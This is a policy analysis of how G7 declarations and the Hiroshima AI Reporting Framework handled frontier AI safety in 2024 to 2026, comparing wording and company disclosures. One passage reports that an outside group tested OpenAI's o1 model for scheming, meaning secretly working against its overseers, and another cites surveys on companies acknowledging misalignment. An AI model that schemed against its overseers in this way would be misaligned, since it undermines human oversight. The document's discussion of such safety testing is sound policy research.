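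Even so, judged only by the space given to AI, this text is the most balanced of the three. The two paragraphs on the Reporting Framework and the brand total about 160 words, slightly more than the ministers wrote about AI in government. Most of the rest is about digital government generally.

### How the texts do on the six checks

The table applies the six questions that the Code of Conduct mostly passed. For the communiqué, it covers only the section on AI.

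| Did the drafters... | March declaration | June communiqué | October statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| name CBRN or cyber misuse? | Barely: "cyber-enabled threats" | No | No |
| name loss of control or unintended behaviour? | No | No | No |
| ask for testing before release? | No | No | No |
| ask for risk or incident reporting? | Partly: plans to monitor the Code | Yes: the Reporting Framework | Yes: the Reporting Framework |
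| give a body a task on frontier risk? | Yes: monitoring tools, with OECD help | Yes: the pilot, before October | Yes: advance the framework by year's end |
| give more space to adoption, energy and growth than to risk? | Yes | Yes | About equal |

The G7 did not retreat from the Code in 2024 as sharply as the "no" answers alone suggest. The Code was a technical guide for developers, and the G7 did not write another that year. In all three texts, ministers or leaders supported work to put the Code into practice, so its list of dangerous capabilities and its advice on testing still stood as voluntary guidance.

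The leaders' October 2023 statement also named none of the Code's seven risks, so Italy's presidency looks better when compared with it. In June 2024 the leaders backed a specific reporting scheme and promised that their institutes would work together, which made the frontier work at their level a little more concrete. The turn towards jobs and adoption was in the ministers' texts and in the new projects, most of which were about using AI.

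This emphasis was not new for the G7, as its 2018 Charlevoix promises show. Since then, the exception seems to be the period from September to December 2023, when ministers concentrated on the developers of advanced systems.

### What the Biden administration accepted

Because the G7 works by consensus, American officials had to accept each of these texts, and they did so while their own government was acting on frontier risk at home. *AI Governance and Geopolitical Challenges* (Marconi, 2025) reports that by late 2024 federal agencies had completed more than a hundred actions under Biden's executive order on AI, including rulemaking on reporting and red-team tests for powerful models. Washington evidently either saw no conflict between a G7 text about small firms and a domestic policy on dangerous capabilities, or did not think the wording worth contesting.

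There is little evidence that officials softened their language in 2024 because they expected Trump to return. The March declaration, which has the strongest emphasis on industry, dates from almost eight months before the election. When the leaders did plan for a possible change in Washington, they hurried to settle things. Kirton notes that their $50 billion loan for Ukraine was to arrive before the next president took office. If they had feared for the safety agenda, they would probably have rushed to strengthen it too.

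The timing therefore rules out one explanation for the shift towards adoption in 2024, but it cannot show whether American policy pushed the G7 further in that direction in 2025.

### Did Italy carry the Hiroshima work forward or dilute it?

Most analysts who followed the presidency thought Italy carried the work forward. Marconi writes that Italy "built on" Japan's efforts and aimed to reconcile innovation with safeguards, and that Japan's former prime minister, Fumio Kishida, praised Italy for taking over the process. Kirton judged the summit's progress on AI "substantial". Italy's Department for Digital Transformation called wider adoption of the Code a "key priority" of the country's presidency in *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework for Advanced AI*.

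Some of this praise is weak evidence. Kishida was unlikely to criticise the partner that had inherited his project, and Kirton was judging all of the summit's work on AI, including jobs. Davies (2024), in *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future*, credits Italy with "several key AI safety initiatives", but her list includes a €1 billion investment in AI technology, better science education and support for carers of the elderly. By that standard, almost any AI policy would count as safety policy. She also urged the leaders to create a G7 board for AI safety and security, which they would probably not have needed if their existing work had covered the subject.

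The year's output is a better test. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, published in March 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defined the task for the year as turning principles into "concrete practices for AI developers and government organizations". Governments received a finished toolkit, while developers received a pilot questionnaire that the OECD turned into a final framework in December. Of the eight initiatives in Marconi's table of results, two concern the Code, and both are stages of the same reporting scheme. The other six concern public services, digital identity, jobs, data flows and development.

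Japan also did some of the Hiroshima work in 2024. Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, with 49 countries and regions, at an OECD meeting on 2 May, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. At Apulia the G7 leaders welcomed the group's support. Maremonti (2024), in *The G7 and AI Governance*, considers Japan's chairing of the OECD's ministerial council that year "instrumental" in keeping the process going. She credits Italy with new momentum and calls the reporting pilot a milestone. But she warns that the G7 risks "stagnation" unless it turns its principles into tangible measures, partly because it has no permanent bodies to carry a policy from one presidency to the next. The two challenges she says Italy added to the agenda, the patchwork of national AI policies and the digital divide between rich and poor countries, are not about frontier safety.

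Fewer writers support the sceptical reading. Shamir and Khullar direct their criticism at the 2025 summit, and Rapson, who comes closest, was making a forecast. On the day the leaders discussed AI, she expected economic priorities to dominate because the G7 began as an economic club, with a focus on chip supply chains and competition from China. She was right about the economic emphasis but only partly right about its content. The leaders welcomed a new contact group on semiconductors, but they wrote much more about jobs and development than about beating China at AI.

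Judging by the texts, "diluted" is a fair description if taken literally. The Code became one item among many in a growing AI agenda, and the G7 stopped naming the dangers it had written the Code to address. But the G7 did not repeal or weaken the Code, and the reporting scheme moved forward on schedule.

Italy's work on jobs also continued after its presidency. In the G7 statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada in June 2025, the leaders promised to "advance implementation of the 2024 G7 Action Plan" on AI at work. Canada therefore inherited a programme for adoption as well as the Code.

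## What did the 2025 Canadian texts say, and what did they leave out?

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025 and hosted the leaders' summit at Kananaskis, Alberta, from 15 to 17 June. The texts from its presidency are critics' best evidence that frontier AI safety receded from the G7 agenda.

Prime Minister Mark Carney avoided a long communiqué, which a dispute over Ukraine could have derailed, and asked the leaders for short joint statements on particular subjects. The United States endorsed each one, as Smith and Snyder report in *Trump-less G7 summit produces consensus on AI, quantum and critical minerals* (2025). President Trump left a day early, but officials had negotiated many of the details beforehand and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, stayed. The AI statement is therefore a full leaders' text whose wording every member accepted, including Britain and Japan, which had led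 international work on advanced AI in 2023.

It isn't public whether any government proposed stronger language on safety. A subject can be missing because the host never tried to include it, which is the explanation Canada eventually gave for the missing statement on Ukraine. An official first blamed American demands for weaker language, according to Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025), but a spokesperson for Carney later said that Canada had never circulated a draft.

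### The leaders' statement on AI for prosperity

The statement the Prime Minister of Canada published on 17 June is 1,804 words long by Kirton's count. About two-fifths of those words are in an annex, the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap. Global News called the statement the leaders' most detailed on AI to date. Nearly all the detail is in promises about the public sector, small firms, energy and developing countries.

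For the public sector, the leaders set up a G7 AI Network of government specialists to work out how to extend successful projects and catalogue AI tools that members could share. Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" and planned workshops called "Rapid Solution Labs" on the obstacles officials face in adopting AI. Ministers were to explore "strategic investments", including in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. This was the leaders' only mention of such models, which had prompted the G7 to write a code of conduct in 2023.

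The texts did say that governments should respect human rights and privacy and promote "transparency, fairness, and accountability". These conditions protect citizens from careless or unfair use of AI by officials, and they would apply equally to a simple program that sorts benefit claims.

The Roadmap is meant to help small firms move "from uncertainty to opportunity". The leaders promised to keep investing in adoption programmes, publish a common blueprint, expand exchanges of skilled people and develop tools that build confidence in AI. They also offered help with computing power and with using "open and closed source AI models", but did not address whether any of those models might be dangerous.

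On energy, the leaders conceded that wider use of AI would "place growing pressure on our energy grids". Shamir and Khullar cite RAND Corporation research which found that AI data centres could need up to 68 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2027. The leaders promised to cooperate on supplying data centres with power, making models more efficient and using AI to run energy systems better.

They also promised to help developing countries with AI infrastructure and skills, mostly by coordinating existing programmes. The programmes they listed as ways to "increase access to AI for everyone" included the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which had dealt with the governance of advanced AI.

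### What the leaders wrote about risk

The word "safety" does not appear in the Kananaskis statement, as Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, published in Lawfare. G7 leaders had already used the word at Charlevoix in 2018. The word "risks" appears once at Kananaskis, where the leaders "hear the concerns" of developing countries about "risks of disruption and exclusion".

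The leaders' worries were mostly economic. Besides the strain on electricity grids, they mentioned "challenges for our labour markets" and the effects of AI on business models and job security in the cultural and creative industries. Global News noted that they didn't explain how they would prevent large-scale job losses. Kraus pointed out that they didn't mention deepfake fraud or biological threats that AI makes worse.

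The phrase that comes closest to covering severe harm is "negative externalities". The leaders wanted AI that "benefits people, mitigates negative externalities, and promotes our national security". In economics, a negative externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the transaction. Taken literally, the term would cover an epidemic that somebody started with a chatbot's help or an AI system that its developer could no longer stop, but also noise from a data centre. The leaders used the term four times, and the only two uses with a clear subject are in the passages on energy. The phrase seems unlikely to lead a developer to test a model for bioweapons knowledge.

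The Kananaskis statement is better compared with the previous year's Apulia communiqué than with the Code of Conduct, because leaders of the same seven countries agreed to both texts at summits. In Apulia, the leaders promised to "manage the risks" of AI, take a "risk-based approach" to governing it, and bring their national AI institutes closer together. They also promised to build on the AI summit in Seoul, where leading developers made voluntary commitments on frontier safety. The Kananaskis statement includes none of these promises. The Apulia wording was vague, but officials could cite it when they asked for money or a meeting.

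A general dislike of the word "risk" cannot explain the gap, because on the same day the same leaders applied it to quantum technologies, which use the physics of very small particles for computing and measurement. According to Kirton's list of commitments, they agreed a "common vision" in which they promised to "increase understanding of risks associated with quantum technologies" and to set up a working group that would, among other things, assess the technologies' effects on society. They made no such promise for AI, which is already in wide use.

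The narrative part of the chair's summary that Canada wrote for the summit (G7, 2025) mentions "accelerating the digital transition" but not AI. Its phrase "safety and security of communities" refers to foreign interference, people-smuggling, drugs and wildfires.

### From "safe" to "responsible"

At Kananaskis, the leaders also dropped the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the G7 had used since September 2023. They wrote "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI instead, once in the statement and once in the annex. The old phrase survives only in the title of the 2024 action plan on AI at work. Haeck, Djuric and Verhelst reported for Politico in *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion* (2025) that the new wording was in the draft before the leaders finished their talks. The technology ministers then used the new wording in December.

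A second change of the same kind has drawn less notice. In Apulia the leaders had offered developing countries "safe, secure and inclusive" tools. At Kananaskis they offered "trusted and secure AI technology". One missing word could be an accident of drafting, but officials also replaced a set phrase in the same text, so somebody most likely wanted "safe" taken out.

The change matters in principle because "secure" need not cover unintended harm. "Responsible" partly covers it, since a responsible developer would presumably test for malfunctions, but the word describes how people behave and sets no standard for the system itself. G7 leaders had already used the word in May 2023, when they promised to "promote responsible AI".

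Still, one dropped word is weak evidence. The old phrase had already lost most of its meaning by March 2024, when the ministers used it repeatedly to describe AI that companies should adopt. Officials also still used "safe" in 2025. In October the energy ministers wanted a "safe and responsible application" of AI in the energy industry, and Canada's blueprint for small firms referred to "safe and responsible experimentation."

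The change is also much harder to see in French and Japanese. In the French version of the G7 (2025) statement, the new formula is "sûre, responsable et de confiance". "Sûre" can mean either safe or secure, and it also appears in the French title of the 2024 action plan, so a French reader could compare the two without noticing that safety had gone. In Japan's translation, the new formula, like the old one, begins with "安全" (anzen), the ordinary word for "safe". The term that disappears is "安心" (anshin), which means something like peace of mind.

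Translations are imperfect evidence, though. In the English text, the leaders promise to "power AI". The French version clearly means supplying AI with energy, but in the Japanese version the leaders promise to strengthen AI. The English text is probably the better guide to what negotiators argued over. Even so, Japanese officials who relied on their own government's version had no reason to think the G7 had stopped asking for safe AI.

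### The energy ministers in Toronto

In Toronto, the energy ministers agreed on the plan the leaders had requested, the G7 (2025) *Energy and AI Work Plan*, which Canada published on 31 October. Australia, South Korea and Ukraine also endorsed it.

Most of the plan is about electricity. The ministers promised to secure a reliable and affordable supply for data centres, place the centres where they put less strain on the grid, and share ways of reducing demand at busy times. They also wanted energy companies to use more AI, and proposed sharing data and examples to overcome "AI adoption hesitancy". They proposed exploring the use of AI to cut the burden of regulatory review for energy projects. They promised to put workers first and not to replace them.

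The last of the plan's eight points covers security. The ministers wrote that data centres and the energy systems around them should be protected to reduce "the risk of infiltration or influence". They also encouraged "secure and responsible deployment of AI in critical energy infrastructure" to reduce cyber threats.

This overlaps with the 2023 Code, because data centres hold the model weights that the Code asked developers to guard. Shamir and Khullar had listed stolen weights and attacks on data centres among the dangers on which the G7 should cooperate. But the ministers didn't mention weights or models, and their wording could apply equally to other infrastructure, such as a telephone exchange.

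The ministers in Toronto never addressed what happens if an AI system running part of a power grid makes a mistake by itself, a safety question closer to their own field. The plan promotes AI in "real-time energy operations", meaning the minute-to-minute running of power systems. The Code had listed the capacity to "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" among the risks to test for. The ministers wrote about people attacking such systems and about "responsible" deployment. The only reporting they encouraged was on how much energy and other resources AI uses.

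### The technology ministers in Montréal

Canada's last ministerial meeting on AI took place in Montréal on 8 and 9 December. The AI section of the industry, digital and technology ministers' declaration (G7, 2025) is titled "Artificial Intelligence for Growth" and is mostly a progress report on the leaders' Roadmap. The AI Network had met, the workshops had taken place, Canada had finished the blueprint for small firms, and the G7 had published a toolkit to help businesses use AI responsibly.

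The ministers went slightly further on risk than the leaders had. They recognised a "need to increase trust in AI systems", both in how developers build them and in how customers use them, for example through "sector-specific and risk-based approaches". They also credited the Reporting Framework with making "advanced AI systems" more transparent, using a term that the leaders hadn't used in June. However, they set no new requirement, and encouraged the OECD to "explore opportunities" to make it easier to take part in the framework by helping people understand the reports that companies publish.

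The declaration's other security passages deal with supply chains, semiconductors, internet-connected devices, research, and medical supplies for epidemics. The ministers didn't connect any of these with AI misuse, such as whether AI might help someone cause an epidemic.

The G7's *The SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) is the main product of the meeting. Canada wrote it with input from the other members, and the ministers only "welcome" it in their statement, so its exact wording doesn't bind them. Canada started from the gap in AI use between large and small companies. In Germany, 48.2 percent of large firms used AI, compared with 16.9 percent of those with 10 to 49 employees. In the United States, the official figures were 7.2 percent for large firms and 3.4 percent for those with 10 to 19. National surveys use different methods, so comparing countries means little, but large firms were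 ahead in every country with figures for both.

Canada's Blueprint listed poor broadband, a lack of usable data, scarce skills, expensive finance and uncertain regulation as the main obstacles to AI adoption. It also listed "fear of job loss" as something that can delay adoption. In 2024 Giorgia Meloni had treated job losses as the chief danger of AI, whereas the Blueprint treats workers' fear of them as part of the problem that managers have to solve.

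The fourth of the Blueprint's five principles is "Promote Secure, Responsible and Trustworthy AI". It takes up two sentences in the full list, where Canada advised small firms that they would "benefit from seeking to align their efforts" with these aims. Elsewhere, Canada used "frontier companies" to mean companies that use AI in most of their operations, such as a manufacturer that runs its planning on it, rather than developers of the most capable models.

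In the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which all the ministers agreed to, risk mostly means a firm's own legal or reputational risk. The ministers worried that if nobody addressed these concerns, firms might avoid AI or use it "in inappropriate ways". They named health care, finance and critical infrastructure as "high-risk domains" where AI must be accurate and reliable. They also suggested piloting AI and introducing it in stages, which is sensible advice for buyers but doesn't involve developers.

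The ministers' passage on open models shows how far the G7's attention had moved from developers. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The ministers wanted to explore how such models could lower costs for small firms. They also said that people should manage the models responsibly, but their stated reason was "to promote their continuing relevance".

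### The six checks on the 2025 texts

The table uses the same six questions as before. It covers only the AI section of the Montréal declaration. The Blueprint is Canada's own document, so the last column covers the ministers' agreed statement on it instead.

| Did the drafters... | Leaders' statement, June | Energy plan, October | Montréal declaration, December | Statement on the Blueprint, December |
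|---|---|---|---|---|
| name CBRN or cyber misuse? | No | Barely: "cyber-based threats" to energy systems | No | No |
| name loss of control or unintended behaviour? | No | No | No | No |
| ask for testing before release? | No | No | No | No |
| ask for risk or incident reporting? | Barely: "raise awareness" of the Reporting Framework | No: only energy and resource use | Yes: the Reporting Framework, voluntary | No |
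| give a body a task on frontier risk? | No | No | Barely: the OECD could help people read reports | No |
| give more space to adoption, energy and growth than to risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are the weakest results of any year so far, but the first three rows were almost the same under Italy's presidency. The main loss in 2025 was follow-up. In Apulia, the leaders wanted a pilot of the Reporting Framework by a particular meeting and a label for participating companies. At Kananaskis, they offered only to publicize the framework.

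Progress on the framework partly explains this. It was finished by the summer of 2025 and companies were already submitting reports, so the leaders no longer needed to order a pilot. But they could have asked for an improved version or a review of the first reports. At Kananaskis they gave their ministers specific tasks on government adoption and energy, and gave nobody an equivalent task on frontier risk. The ministers delivered the energy plan two months before its deadline. Members were also funding adoption. Canada, for example, listed $174 million over three years for its domestic programmes in a G7 account of how members were carrying out the Roadmap.

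### The critics and the reply to them

Politico's reporters were the first to criticize the statement, while the summit was still going on. Haeck and colleagues described the draft as "a break with the past" and pointed out that it mentioned the Code of Conduct only once. The final text also mentions the Code only once, in the name of the Reporting Framework.

Their comparison with 2023 is a little unfair. They contrasted the draft with a Hiroshima statement in which the leaders recognised "the need to manage risks" and wrote of "keeping humankind at the center". Those words come from a short statement devoted to the Code in October 2023, not from the Hiroshima summit in May, which dealt only briefly with AI. The Kananaskis leaders also kept the idea of a "human-centric approach" in their opening sentence. A comparison with Apulia would be fairer, and it still shows a break, though a smaller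 one.

Kraus argues more broadly that the G7 moved from early enthusiasm in 2016 to growing concern after ChatGPT and then back to enthusiasm, and he calls the 2025 statement "a significant pivot". He says that in 2024 the focus on risks "remained", alongside attention to the benefits. This is true if "risks" includes jobs, bias and disinformation, but much less true of the most capable models, which the Italian texts hardly discussed outside the passages on the Code. Kraus accepts that governments which wait may avoid writing rules too early. For example, a rule might assume that testing can happen once, between training and release, when future systems may keep learning in use. But he thinks it could take years to agree effective international policies, so governments that wait for a crisis may have too little time.

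Shamir and Khullar, both analysts at RAND Europe, were more specific about what the leaders could have done. They proposed joint research on testing models for dangerous capabilities, coordinated disclosure by AI companies based on the existing Code, shared intelligence on attacks that use AI, and joint work on export controls. They argued that no member would lose a competitive advantage by doing any of this. They added that the danger was already practical, since the developer Anthropic had recently placed its Claude Opus 4 model in the company's second-highest safety category. The leaders adopted none of these proposals, which are a good test of the statement because they are modest and require no new law or treaty.

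The Canadian law firm MLT Aikins saw the statement differently. In *G7 leaders reaffirm support for responsible AI deployment*, it described the statement as a strong and unified commitment to AI that benefits people, and as "balancing economic opportunity with ethical stewardship". The firm was writing about deployment, where the statement does contain safeguards, and did not discuss frontier models.

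The best reply to the critics is in the Roadmap, where the leaders wrote that "trust remains essential", especially for small firms using powerful technology, because customers need assurance. If adoption depends on trust and trust depends on safety, a policy for adoption must include safety, even if officials call it something else. The argument has some force, because a serious accident with a frontier model could frighten customers away from all AI products. Kraus himself warns that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would undermine public trust.

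But trust is an unreliable substitute for safety. A shopkeeper choosing an AI booking system wants to know whether it loses orders or leaks customers' data. She has no particular reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent, and her customers would trust the system just as much if it could. Firms competing for trust will tend to fix the faults their customers can see. The G7 wrote the 2023 Code partly to address dangers to people who never chose to use the product, and the leaders at Kananaskis gave no reason to think the market would handle those dangers.

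Defenders can also correctly point out that the G7 never abandoned the Hiroshima Process. The leaders named it five times at Kananaskis, counting mentions of the Friends Group and the Reporting Framework, and promised to build on progress made under the Japanese and Italian presidencies. The ministers named it again in December. No member succeeded in withdrawing the Code, and it seems that none tried.

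In 2023 the G7 addressed the Hiroshima Code of Conduct to the organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. By the end of 2025 its new Hiroshima work was mainly advice for those systems' customers. That year the leaders promised to "translate shared principles into concrete tools for SMEs", and the ministers presented the toolkit for small firms as building on the Hiroshima results.

Days before the summit, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, urged Canada to strengthen the Reporting Framework. They wanted the G7 to encourage governments to make reporting compulsory, and they proposed a council to review the reports. They warned that under the existing rules a company could submit false information or describe poor risk management and still be recognised under the Hiroshima label. The label already carried Japan's cherry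 blossom and Italy's olive tree, and they suggested that Canada could earn a maple leaf by improving the scheme. The G7 took less ambitious steps, with leaders choosing to raise awareness of the framework and ministers asking the OECD to consider a guide to reading the reports.

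## Did company reporting under the Hiroshima code keep safety on the agenda?

The Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, is the main evidence that safety work continued after G7 leaders dropped the word "safe" from their usual description of AI in June 2025. OpenAI used it that April to publish an account of how it tests its models for chemical, biological and cyber dangers. More organisations take part now than in 2025, and several leading developers have reported twice. But the OECD doesn't check what they write, and officials can keep a scheme running even if no leader is interested in it.

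### How the scheme works

G7 officials in the digital and technology working group oversaw the first draft of the reporting framework. The OECD supported them, and experts from companies, universities, research institutes and civil society contributed, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD piloted the framework with 20 organisations from 10 countries from 9 July to 6 September 2024. It opened the finished version on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

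An organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if it is in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that follows the OECD's AI principles. These rules seem to exclude Chinese developers, none of which has reported. Participants must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again every year. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Organisations that also commit to the Code appear under the Hiroshima "brand" that the leaders promised in Apulia.

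According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff check only that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove an organisation that turns out to have given inaccurate information or to have acted against its own report, so da Mota and colleagues' warning that a company could submit false information and keep the label is slightly too strong. But somebody other than the staff would probably have to find the problem.

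The first version had 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | What the OECD asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 8 | Classifying risks, testing before release, outside experts |
| Risk management and security | 8 | Acting on test results, privacy, protecting model weights |
| Transparency | 5 | Public reports on a system's abilities, limits and evaluations |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Staff training, handling incidents and telling others about them |
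| Content authentication | 2 | Helping users recognise AI systems and AI-made content |
| Safety research | 4 | Research on safety, security, bias and social effects |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Social benefits, education, development goals |

Most of the 39 questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* are about risk, and some cover testing and incident reporting, which the leaders' 2025 statement does not. But none mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or self-replicating models, all of which the Code lists. The first question is how an organisation classifies risks "such as unreasonable risks", and each organisation decides for itself what those are. That makes sense for a firm that sells scheduling software, which has no reason to discuss nerve agents, but the developer of a very capable model could also answer every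 question without discussing them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic answered

OpenAI chose to discuss these dangers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Its answer to the first question describes two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a model that reaches "High", and before it further develops a model that reaches "Critical". It wrote that it evaluates chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks, as well as "model autonomy", roughly how much a model can do without people directing it.

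The OECD also asked how organisations test whether a system is ready to leave development. OpenAI answered that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model for "scheming", or secretly working against the people in charge of it. METR had tested how well o1 could act autonomously and do AI research. Before launching the earlier GPT-4o, OpenAI had given more than 100 outside testers access to versions of it for several months.

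These answers cover the first two risks on the Code's list and come close to covering self-replication. OpenAI went further on unintended behaviour than the G7 did in any of its main AI texts that year, but its answers on risk and testing include no results and no example of a model it had held back. For results, it referred readers to the "system cards" it publishes with its models.

OpenAI also changed the policy behind these answers on 15 April, the day it submitted them. The new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Model autonomy no longer has its own category, so the report seems to describe the policy that OpenAI was replacing.

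Anthropic reported on the same day but wrote much less. Nearly every answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers the reader to a section of the company's website, the Transparency Hub. For example, its answer on how it tests models before release is one sentence naming the relevant section.

The hub is informative. It describes capability thresholds that, once reached, require Anthropic to tighten security and put safeguards on the model's release. But the company can rewrite these pages whenever it likes, and it has done so. *Voluntary Commitments*, the part of the hub that most of the answers refer to, now identifies which policy Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, a frontier AI law that California adopted later in 2025. The links therefore no longer lead to exactly what Anthropic was disclosing in April 2025.

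### What researchers found in the first reports

The OECD's September 2025 working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed what the first 20 organisations had written about themselves. It reported that many were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how models behave (OECD, 2025). The paper is a useful guide to the methods companies say they use, but these self-descriptions cannot show how well the methods work or how consistently companies apply them.

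The main independent study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), a joint project of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American policy organisations. They read all 24 reports the OECD had received by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed people who had designed the framework or might use it.

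The reports were hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. A third of the reports, including Anthropic's, relied heavily on links. Companies often didn't distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the tests had achieved anything.

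Bogen and colleagues blame the OECD's questions for part of this. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining what it does. But the companies also chose how much to say. Some developers of the largest models gave vaguer answers than smaller firms did, even though they had the most staff and documents to draw on. Telecoms operators and IT service companies reported thoroughly on their committees and legal reviews but said little about the risks of frontier models.

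The survey is weaker evidence than the analysis of the reports because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Even among these people, who were probably more interested in AI governance than most, about half knew of the framework but not in any detail. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. Since the study criticises large developers, there is little reason to think these links softened it much.

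Filling in the questionnaire helped some organisations find gaps in their policies and settle who was responsible for what. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, whose work Bogen and colleagues summarise, interviewed 11 participating organisations, mostly Japanese, and found varied reasons for taking part. The interviewees objected to the researchers' idea of ranking or scoring the reports. Without scores, though, a company gains little by having better safeguards than its competitors.

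### What changed in the 2026 version

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, at an event alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris, after testing it with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), model developers, application developers and deployers can now each concentrate on the questions that fit their role. The new version also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The seven sections remain, but some questions have changed, and participants now choose from set answers as well as writing their own, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要* (2026).

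Bogen and colleagues had recommended several of these changes four months earlier, including different questions for different roles and a mix of set and open answers. They also suggested a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations with few resources, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations in the main framework. Instead, the OECD simplified the main framework "with a particular focus on small and medium enterprises" (OECD, 2026). The G7's interest in small firms, which dominated the texts of Canada's 2025 presidency, now extended to its main safety instrument.

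Structured answers should be easier to compare, but they help only if the OECD asks the right questions. In *Unmitigated?*, a study led by the research group MIT FutureTech, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) object that version 2.0 still doesn't ask which risks a company faces or which safeguards address each one. A company can therefore list its tests and safeguards without showing that they relate to its most dangerous product.

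Their own results suggest that companies free to choose which risks to mention often leave out some of the most severe. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against people's intentions. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, which experts had judged to be among the most severe risks. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly traded and have written a good deal about such risks, so the figures probably understate what the leading developers disclose. Even so, they are a good reason to ask companies about each danger by name.

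### Who reports, and who doesn't

The OECD's list of reports confirms the two totals usually quoted, which are 19 reports published by 23 April 2025 and 31 published under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026. The total under the first version eventually reached 25, and four more organisations reported under version 2.0 in November 2026, bringing that total to 35. Comparing 25 with 35 is fairer than comparing 19 with 31, though the growth is similar, at 10 reports rather than 12.

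The increase has little to do with frontier AI. Of the 31 organisations in October, 16 had reported before. Nine of the 15 newcomers are French, and no French organisation had reported under the first version. The nine include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, so it probably recruited the French newcomers. Only one newcomer, the Canadian company Cohere, is known for building large general-purpose models.

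The table shows where the main Western developers of such models stood in late November 2026.

| Developer | First version (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported in April | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported in April | Reported |
| Microsoft | Reported in April | Reported |
| Google | Reported in April | Apparently reported |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported in October | Pledged, no report yet |
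| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, no report yet |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |

The scheme covers frontier companies well for a voluntary one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all joined and returned for a second round, but Meta and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, have never taken part.

Pledges to report have not reliably led to reports. When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework, it named more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it, but about 20 had done so six months later. Of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised the OECD on the framework's design, fewer than half had reported by the time Bogen and colleagues wrote their study.

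### The Friends Group and its Action Plan

Japan has done the most to spread the Hiroshima process beyond the G7. In February 2025 it hosted the first in-person meeting of the Friends Group, the governments that support the process, in Tokyo and launched a Partners' Community for companies and international organisations (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, 2025).

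The Friends Group and the Partners' Community have both grown quickly. In October 2025 the Friends Group had 57 countries and one region, and the Partners' Community had 26 organisations, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025). In 2026 a Japanese news article, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), put the totals at 70 countries and regions and 52 organisations.

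Joining the Friends Group commits a government to very little, since members only have to support the "spirit" of the process. Membership also doesn't give a country's companies the right to report. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose organisations the OECD's eligibility rules exclude.

The group met again in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026 and agreed the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) Action Plan, in which all the projects are voluntary. Half of the plan is about AI governance, including workshops on the Reporting Framework and a study of how different countries' rules fit together. The other half is about "social deployment", such as courses in AI skills and a collection of useful applications.

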